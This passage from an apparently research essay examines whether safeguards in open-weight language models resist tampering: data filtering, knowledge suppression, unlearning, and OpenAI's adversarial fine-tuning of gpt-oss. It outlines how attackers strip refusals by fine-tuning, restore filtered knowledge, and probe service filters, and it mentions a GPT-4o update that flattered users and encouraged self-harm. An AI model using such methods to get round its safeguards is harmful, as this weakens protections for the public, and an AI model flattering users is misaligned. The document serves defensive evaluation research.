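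Data filtering provides the clearest evidence so far that a defense can become more effective as models get larger. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They compared removing whole medical documents with token filtering, which removes only the medical words and phrases inside documents.

Compute slowdown measures the effect of filtering. If a model trained on filtered data predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computation, the slowdown is 30. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for document filtering and more than 7,000 for the most effective form of token filtering. Both figures grew with model size.

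Even as the slowdown grows, filtered models still gain medical knowledge with size, only more slowly than unfiltered ones. Suppose a developer trains a filtered model with 1,000 times the computation of the 1.8-billion-parameter model. If the slowdown stayed at 30, the new model would match the medical knowledge of an unfiltered model trained with 33 times the smaller model's computation. If the slowdown were 7,000, it would match an unfiltered model trained with only a seventh of the smaller model's computation. Whether filtering protects a frontier model therefore depends on the slowdown at sizes far beyond those tested. Rathi and Radford think the trend could reverse, and they call for experiments above 7 billion parameters.

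They also fine-tuned the models on medical text until each predicted it as well as its unfiltered counterpart. Larger models needed less fine-tuning as a share of their pretraining. That share fell faster with model size for RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. At 1.8 billion parameters, token filtering took 13 times as much fine-tuning to undo as RMU.

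*DETER*, by a different research group, repeats much of this design and adds a method that actively suppresses medical knowledge throughout pretraining. It alternates ordinary training on filtered data with occasional steps that make the model worse at predicting medical documents. The table shows how many thousand tokens of medical papers an attacker needed to match the unfiltered model of the same size:

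| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

Suppression's advantage over document filtering grew from 3 times to 20 times, while RMU's stayed almost flat. Token filtering again did better in larger models, but at about 1 billion parameters it required only 2.2 times as much retraining as document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures imply a factor of almost 9 at 1.8 billion. The two groups therefore agree that token filtering's advantage grows with model size, but disagree on how much.

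Whether suppression gets easier or harder to undo as models grow depends on the unit. *DETER* trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the retraining needed to undo suppression fell from 0.017% of pretraining to 0.010%. But an outside attacker pays for the total computation, which rose about 49-fold because larger models needed more retraining tokens and more computation per token. The attacker's target also rose, because a larger unfiltered model knows more medicine, so an attacker who needed only a fixed level of skill would have had an easier task than the table suggests.

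The researchers also changed the settings for the largest model, using weaker suppression and removing more tokens. When tested on medical questions rather than on predicting medical text, the suppressed models were no better protected than the token-filtered ones after a longer attack. The trend is encouraging for defenders, but it covers only a ninefold range of model sizes, all well below the 7 billion parameters of a typical released checkpoint.

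A filter that suits small models may also be a poor choice for large ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, 2026) studies filters that remove low-quality text and suggests that developers with enough computing power may do better without them. This finding concerns a model's usefulness, so it doesn't show that safety filtering stops working. It does suggest that the commercial cost of filtering should be measured separately in large models.

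### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The largest model in this literature that researchers attacked with serious resources is gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with about 120 billion parameters. Before its release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a nearly final version to make it as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good data and several million dollars' worth of computing, which is too little to train such a model from scratch.

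They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and with a little tuning it kept its general abilities. Ordinary refusal training was therefore no harder to remove at this size than in small models. Hossain and colleagues got the same result with models of 32 and 70 billion parameters.

Wallace and colleagues then trained the model on biology problems and taught it to use a web browser better. In their own tests, it scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model sold only as a service, on one biology benchmark and lower on the rest. In tests with the nonprofit SecureBio, the two models performed about equally. Training on computer security problems barely helped. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group concluded that neither modified version reached the company's "High" risk level.

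In this test, the claim that the model refuses dangerous requests failed completely, but the claim that an attacker couldn't raise its abilities to the High level survived. The testers were unusually capable and had OpenAI's own training software, so their failure to reach High is better evidence than most. But they acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools simple, and they didn't try further pretraining on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

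Defenses also contributed little to the claim's survival. The model stayed below High because it wasn't capable enough, and the same attack could well succeed on a stronger model. In August 2025, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed systems, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. The result applies only to the model tested and gives no reason to expect the next one to be safe.

The test also produced a discouraging result about filtering. OpenAI had reused a filter for hazardous material to cut several of gpt-oss's biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of o4-mini whose refusals they had removed. The two models have similar general abilities, but OpenAI had not cut o4-mini's biology data in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but gpt-oss did about as well as its general abilities would predict.

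This doesn't contradict the results for strictly filtered models such as Deep Ignorance. Halving a dataset is a mild intervention, since a fact that appeared in 200 documents would still appear in about 100. The comparison also used two different models instead of the same model trained with and without the missing data, so other differences could have hidden a modest effect. Casper and colleagues conclude from the mixed results that the effect of filtering may depend on how developers carry it out. They consider it an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

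Wallace and colleagues point out that if halving the biology data made little difference, an attacker might gain little by putting the missing half back. That would make the attack less useful, but only because the model had learned most of the material anyway.

### From weights to a service

People who download a model can switch off any filter that comes with it. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can screen requests and answers, verify its customers' identities, and suspend accounts that keep probing for weaknesses. It can also withdraw a faulty model. Casper and colleagues cite an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI reversed after outsiders found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b this way, because people were downloading it millions of times a month.

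Broken weights therefore need not mean a broken service. Let f be the share of harmful attempts that get past a service's filters, and w the share of those that the model answers. The attack success rate against the whole service is

s = fw

Suppose attackers have broken Ballast, the invented technique, so that w is 60%. If the filters let through 0.2% of harmful attempts, the success rate is 0.12%. An attack that requires fine-tuning may not apply, because customers can't change the weights.

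The same formula shows why a service's resistance to attack is weak evidence about its model. With no safety training, w might be 95% and the success rate 0.19%. Testers who made 300 independent attempts would then have a 57% chance of finding nothing, compared with 70% for the broken Ballast model. Because these chances are almost the same, a clean result mainly reflects the filters. If someone stole the weights or the company later published them, the filters would no longer apply and only w would matter.

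Good attackers try to change f by looking for requests that get past the filters and get the model to comply. In Anthropic's public test of its Constitutional Classifiers, four participants got answers to every forbidden question. A model that resists on its own can make this search much harder, so a technique with a modest effect on bare weights may still be valuable as one layer of a service. To measure that value, testers need to attack the service with and without the technique while keeping everything else the same.

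Some companies offer fine-tuning services that let customers, including attackers, change a copy of the model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* reports that GPT models remained vulnerable to poisoned training data despite OpenAI's moderation of that data. A weakness to fine-tuning found in a small open checkpoint is therefore directly relevant to these services.

A service can be more dangerous than its weights alone if it gives the model new tools, such as a search tool that supplies the information filtering removed. In the gpt-oss test, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding web browsing. Testers who study a filtered model without its tools would miss this risk. Rathi and Radford recommend combining filtering with other safeguards, and suggest that a company could offer a filtered model to the public and an unfiltered one to trusted users.

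### Whether breaks carry over better than survivals

Many readers would, with good reason, expect a break at 7 billion parameters to predict a break at frontier scale, but give a survival much less weight. Some breaks expose a weakness unrelated to model size, such as the harmful knowledge RepNoise left in the weights. Ordinary refusal training has also failed under fine-tuning at every size tested, up to 120 billion parameters.

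A checkpoint's survival can fail to carry over to a frontier deployment for more reasons than a break can. A larger model learns faster from the attacker's data, and a famous model attracts far more attackers than a research checkpoint. Howe and colleagues point out that a defense that resists today's best attacks will later have to protect larger models against attackers with more computing power. They also found that training against a weak attack lowered a stronger attack's success rate on small models from above 95% to below 75%, but did little for larger ones.

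Conversely, some defenses fail on small models because the models are small. A defense has to separate harmful knowledge from similar harmless knowledge, and a small model may represent them in much the same way. *DETER* offers this explanation for one of its results. Starting suppression at the beginning of pretraining did more damage to the ordinary abilities of small models than starting later. At 521 million parameters, the early start preserved those abilities better than a late one and kept about 85% of its resistance. A laboratory that had tested only the smallest model would have had reason to abandon the early start.

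TAR might have suffered from a similar limitation. Its second checkpoint gave garbled answers about harmless biology, and a larger model might lose the dangerous knowledge without losing the rest. Nobody has shown this, and it wouldn't explain why a gentle start to fine-tuning broke the checkpoint. But a critic can't rule it out by testing only 8-billion-parameter models.

The usual view also confuses how often a result repeats with how much it tells us. Suppose researchers tested 100 techniques at both sizes and found the following:

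| Result at 7 billion parameters | Broken at frontier scale | Held at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|
| 80 techniques broken | 76 | 4 |
| 20 techniques survived | 12 | 8 |

In this invented example, 95% of the techniques that broke at 7 billion parameters also broke at frontier scale, while only 40% of those that survived at 7 billion survived again. Overall, 88% of the techniques broke at frontier scale. A break at 7 billion parameters therefore raises the probability of failure from 88% to 95%, whereas a survival lowers it to 60%. The survival is more informative because it changes the estimate more, even though it predicts the frontier result less reliably.

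The evidence so far fits the usual view best for techniques meant to preserve refusals under fine-tuning. The larger models tested had only ordinary refusal training, and fine-tuning overcame it about as thoroughly as it did in small models. Larger Qwen2.5 chat models, however, resisted attacks on the input better than smaller ones did. Filtering and suppression during pretraining also worked better by several measures as models grew, up to 1.8 billion parameters, so breaking these defenses in a small model would be weaker evidence that they would fail in a large one. Their survival at 7 billion parameters would still be weak evidence that they would hold in frontier models, because the trend could reverse at larger sizes.

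### A scaling series that would decide it

Researchers could settle much of this by applying the same techniques to a series of models that differ only in size. They would need to include both techniques that attackers have broken at 7 or 8 billion parameters and techniques that have survived there, so that they can compare how well each kind of result carries over to larger models.

Researchers could study techniques applied after pretraining, such as circuit breakers and TAR, at different sizes largely with existing models. The Qwen2.5 family has seven sizes, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Researchers could treat a copy of each model, keep an untreated copy for comparison, and repeat the series on a second family. They should also train several treated versions at the smaller sizes to measure how much results vary between runs. Filtering is harder to study because every model must be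 pretrained from scratch, which would be very expensive at the largest sizes.

The researchers should retune both the defense and the attack at each size, since settings that work well at 1 billion parameters may work poorly at 70 billion. They should compare treated models that have lost the same share of their ordinary abilities. They should also plant a known weakness in some models at every size to check that the attack hasn't become worse at finding it. People other than the inventors should design at least some of the attacks.

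The main result should be the cost of a successful attack, in computation as well as in training tokens. For a technique that preserves refusals, let R(N) be the cost of breaking the treated model with N parameters divided by the cost of breaking its untreated copy. A power law provides a simple summary:

R(N) = R₀(N/N₀)ᵇ

Here R₀ is the ratio at a reference size N₀. If a technique broken at 8 billion parameters has a ratio near 1 at every size, the break carries over to larger models. If b is clearly positive and the ratio becomes large, the result on the small model was misleading. A negative b for a technique that survived at 8 billion parameters would mean that its protection weakens as models grow. The ratio doesn't work for filtering, because an unfiltered model already has the knowledge that filtering removes. Researchers would have to report the resources the attacker needs directly.

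The published results from *DETER* show why the series must extend to large models. Its ratio compares suppression with document filtering. When a power law is fitted to all four model sizes, the exponent b is about 0.93, but it is 0.99 for the three smallest models and 0.60 for the two largest. Extrapolating from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters with exponents of 0.60 and 0.99 gives suppression an advantage of about 300 to 1,900 times at the larger size.

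Even the higher figure might not stop a determined attacker. If document filtering still took about 100,000 tokens to undo, suppression would take about 190 million, which is less than the 300 million tokens O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. The ratio can therefore improve while an attack remains feasible.

To test whether results from small models predict results for large ones, the researchers should forecast the largest model's result from the smaller models' results alone, and publish the forecast before anyone attacks the largest model. An accurate forecast would justify some trust in the trend slightly beyond the largest size tested. If the forecast were badly wrong, a laboratory would have to attack its own frontier model before claiming that the technique protects it.

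## What a release must include for its test to be informative

Outsiders can't run a scaling series, or even a good test of one model, unless developers publish the right materials. Many releases include little more than the weights and a short model card.

### Which materials test which claim

Testers can refute a claim about a checkpoint if the release includes the weights and states the claim. If their attacks fail, they also need at least the untreated base model, the test requests and the code that scored the answers to find out whether the attacks were any good.

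*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends publishing the exact model behind the reported results, since figures for a different one may not be comparable. It also recommends publishing the source code, because a short conference paper rarely has room for every detail of a defense. For their 2018 study of image defenses, Athalye and his co-authors spent five times as long rebuilding defenses as attacking them.

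Saving testers that time also helps a developer whose defense is good. Suppose a team has 60 hours, and each hour of attack has a 5% chance of finding a weakness if one exists. If the team spends 50 of those hours rebuilding the defense, its detection power is about 0.40, and surviving the test multiplies the odds that the defense is robust by about 1.7. If the team can spend all 60 hours attacking, its detection power is about 0.95, and survival multiplies those odds by about 22.

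To test the technique claim, outsiders need the training code, data and settings so they can look for mistakes, as Qi and colleagues did with RepNoise, and train the model again. Developers can save them some retraining by publishing several runs that differ only in the random seed, for each of two or more base models. They should include the runs that turned out badly. Breaking five independently trained models supports a much stronger conclusion about a technique than breaking one.

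Data filtering is harder to check, because few outsiders can afford to repeat the pretraining and they can't tell from the weights which documents the developers removed. Casper and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that could let a developer show that it left certain data out of training, but these proofs still require far too much computation for models with billions of parameters.

Testing a claim about a deployment requires access to the service itself. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends separate reports for each major way a company offers a model, because safeguards may differ between platforms and customer types.

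### A claim fixed in advance

Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim about a defense is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. If a developer says only that a model is "robust", it can dismiss any successful attack as unfair, and a critic can count any attack as a refutation. The developer can prevent both by publishing the threat model before the attacks begin.

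Suppose the makers of Ballast, the invented technique, apply it to a model with 8 billion parameters. They could publish these terms with the weights:

| Item | Ballast-8B version 1.0, claim A |
|---|---|
| Weights | The files whose digital fingerprints appear in the release notes |
| Attacker's goal | Specific, usable answers to forbidden requests |
| Attacker's knowledge | Everything about the defense, including its code and training data |
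| Attacker's access | Any prompt and any change to the weights or activations, but no search tools or supplied documents |
| Attack budget | At most 500 training steps of 64 examples each for the attacked model, and 200 processor-hours in total, including discarded runs; unlimited time for planning |
| Test requests | 300 public requests for developing attacks and 300 secret ones for scoring, with one answer to each |
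| Break | The model answers more than 30 of the secret requests, two human readers confirm the answers, and the attack passes 30 again on 300 new requests |
| Capability loss from the attack | The attacked model keeps at least 90% of the released model's score on a test of general knowledge |
| Capability loss from the defense | The released model scores within 2 percentage points of the base model on knowledge, mathematics and programming, and its refusal rate on harmless requests is at most 3 points higher |
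| Other materials | The base model, all code, four more training runs with different seeds, and a log of every attack the makers tried |

The budget limits total computing time because a limit on steps alone would let an attacker try thousands of 500-step runs. At an assumed price of $3 per processor-hour, 200 hours cost $600, so readers can see that this claim doesn't cover a well-funded attacker.

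Test requests can be kept secret without violating the principle that attackers know everything about a defense. Carlini and colleagues accept a small secret if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. The scoring requests meet both conditions if an independent organization writes them and the makers never train on them. The second round of scoring makes it less likely that an attack passes by luck. An attack with a true success rate of 8% has about a 9% chance of passing 30 in one round, but less than a 1% chance of doing so twice.

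Now suppose four teams report results:

- One gets 45 answers in the first round and 41 in the second after 480 steps, with little damage to the model. This is a break.
- Another gets 150 answers but needs 900 steps. This isn't a break, but Carlini and colleagues consider such results useful research, so the makers should still list it.
- A third gets 90 answers from a model that has lost half its general knowledge. The claim survives.
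- The fourth attacks nothing, but finds that the released model scores 6 points below the base model in programming. This refutes the part of the claim about the defense's own cost.

### New versions and old records

If the makers repair the model, they should call it version 1.1 and start a new record for it, because the new version may do better or worse than the old one on the same tests. TAR's second checkpoint no longer leaked knowledge through the chat format, but it was much worse than the first at answering harmless biology questions.

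Testers who published their scripts can quickly rerun old attacks on version 1.1, and the results become part of that version's record. They should mark the attacks that the repair was designed to stop, since surviving those is weaker evidence. The break of version 1.0 still counts against Ballast as a technique, because a technique's record covers every model made with it.

The claim needs its own label because it can change while the weights stay the same. If the makers reduce the budget to 200 steps, the new claim is claim B, and claim A stays on record as refuted. Earlier attacks on the same weights count toward claim B only if they fall within its limits. With these labels, readers of the TAR papers could have seen at once that a claim about 5,000 steps had become one about several hundred.

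### Publishing the attacks that failed

Suppose outsiders test 100 checkpoints and break 40. If they publish 90% of the breaks and 10% of the failed attempts, the literature will contain 36 breaks and 6 failed attempts, and readers will think that 86% of the checkpoints are breakable. If companies control publication and reverse those percentages, the same tests will produce 4 published breaks and 54 published failed attempts, and the apparent rate will be 7%.

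A useful report of a failed attack gives the type of attack, the settings tried, the number of runs, and the hours of computing and human work. Without these details, "we tried fine-tuning and it failed" could describe one afternoon of work or three months. The report also gives the best result, even if it fell short of a break, and shows whether the attack worked on a positive control.

Selection can also happen within a single paper. The version of the TAR paper that Qi and colleagues examined averaged its main results over 28 attacks. Twenty used the same fine-tuning approach on one dataset with different settings. Only two used the method that largely defeated TAR, which trains a small set of added parameters. If two attacks restored accuracy to 70% and the other 26 left it at 25%, the average would be 28%, which looks like almost complete resistance. A log should therefore list each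 attack separately, with the most successful one first.

Tramèr and colleagues avoided one kind of selection by reporting on every defense they had initially chosen, whatever the outcome. They also described their steps in the order they took them, without revising the account afterward to make the flaws look easy to find. Testers could go further by announcing each attempt beforehand, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Readers would then notice if an announced attempt was never reported.

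Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers who find a jailbreak have no safe and reliable way to tell AI companies about it. Keeping an attack private protects users less when the checkpoint has been released, because a company can usually fix its own service but nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. If the model is dangerous, testers can still publish the type of attack, its budget and its result without the details needed to carry it out.

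### A release that corrected its critic

Fabien Roger, who developed the test for recovered knowledge with Deeb, publicly doubted the circuit-breaker paper. He estimated a 70% chance that a simpler method, a classifier that monitors activations, would match or beat circuit breakers if trained carefully on the same data.

About a month later, Zou and colleagues released their code along with new classifier experiments, and Roger spent a day running it. He judged their classifier reasonable, though he found a small mistake that had given it less training data than the circuit breakers. Correcting this didn't change the results much. The classifier did better than the paper's earlier comparison methods but clearly worse than circuit breakers, so Roger declared his prediction false.

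He had also predicted that attacks would work much better with the adversarial material before the request than after it, as he had seen with another defense. On 50 prompts, the success rates were 56% before and 50% after. The sample is too small to rule out a 20-point advantage, but the result gives little support for a large one. Both rates were higher than those in the paper. He later realized this was because he had relied on the automatic judge alone, while Zou and colleagues had also checked its verdicts by hand.

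The release also let Roger correct the inventors' account of their method. They had described it as interrupting a model that starts to write something harmful, but he found that the treated Llama-3 model usually refused at once. He still believed that a classifier would do equally well if someone put as much work into it.

A commenter then suggested that circuit breakers had done better only because they adjust more of the model's parameters. Roger quickly trained a classifier with more adjustable parameters, and it did worse than the simple one, though he warned that he might not have searched enough settings. Without the code and data, they could only have exchanged opinions. Roger's test settled only part of the comparison with classifiers, and the same circuit-breaker checkpoints failed completely against the stronger attack by Schwinn and Geisler.

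### Published guidance

Carlini and colleagues wrote a checklist for researchers who propose defenses. It covers much of what the Ballast claim contains: a precise threat model, adaptive attacks, all attack settings, and accuracy when nobody is attacking. They warn that a completely ineffective defense could satisfy every item and that some of the strongest defenses don't, so a completed checklist is weak evidence of robustness. The checklist doesn't include training the same defense more than once, which makes it more helpful for checkpoint claims than for technique claims.

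In February 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, which describes five steps for companies that operate AI services: state what the safeguards must achieve, list the safeguards, gather evidence, plan regular reassessments, and decide whether all this is sufficient. One example requirement is that safeguards prevent users from carrying out malicious cyberattacks with the model. A single successful attack by anyone would show that this requirement, taken literally, had not been met. AISI recommends adding which attackers the company has in mind and what it assumes about them. A testable claim would also need to specify a budget.

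The two sets of guidance differ most over secrecy. Carlini and colleagues want the code and model to be public. AISI accepts that a company may withhold commercially sensitive details from some parties. It suggests that outside organizations gather or review the evidence and that the company publish a redacted version. Withholding details is reasonable for a closed service, although readers then have to trust the reviewers. It makes less sense for a released checkpoint, because attackers already have the weights.

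AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (August 2025) counts audits with full access to the model and filtering of the training data among the most important measures. It advises auditors to fine-tune the model before release to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it.

### What developers report

Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues examined the documentation for the most popular 2025 language model from each of the ten organizations with the most Hugging Face downloads as of October 15, 2025. The models included Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemma 3. Only OpenAI reported any tampering tests, for gpt-oss. Six of the ten sets of documents mentioned selecting training data for safety, some in only a sentence or two, and none mentioned training the model to resist tampering. Casper and colleagues also checked six image and video models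 and found no tampering tests.

Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may have run tests without reporting them, and they didn't assess the quality of the work developers reported. Their survey also doesn't cover models released since. But for nine of the ten language models, readers of the official documents can't tell whether the developer tried to remove the safeguards or, if so, whether it succeeded. The researchers add that without common tests, developers have an incentive to adopt superficial safeguards that score well.

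### The costs of publishing more

The most serious drawback, as AISI pointed out in July 2026, is that a developer can never withdraw published weights or repair their safeguards. This drawback is usually minor for a research checkpoint built on a public model, because attackers can already download the untreated version. It is much more serious for a frontier model whose weights have never been public.

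The data used to train the defense may be more dangerous to release than the weights. Many techniques require a collection of harmful text, and O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the main thing an attacker lacks. Publishing the collection may give attackers that data. Developers could share it only with vetted testers, but then fewer people could retrain the model and check the technique claim.

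More training runs and better records also cost money, and developers have little reason to pay for them. Casper and colleagues say private companies have limited incentives to work on safeguards for open models, because any such safeguard can withstand only so much tampering. Some major developers also discourage outside testing through legal terms or technical obstacles that affect even good-faith researchers.

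Developers can reduce the risk by releasing a model in stages, starting with a small group of testers who have full access. If the claim is about a technique, they can also replace the dangerous subject with a harmless one, as Rathi and Radford did with medicine, and publish all the data, code, failed runs and successful attacks. Outsiders can then test the technique without restrictions, though someone still has to show that it works equally well on the dangerous subject.
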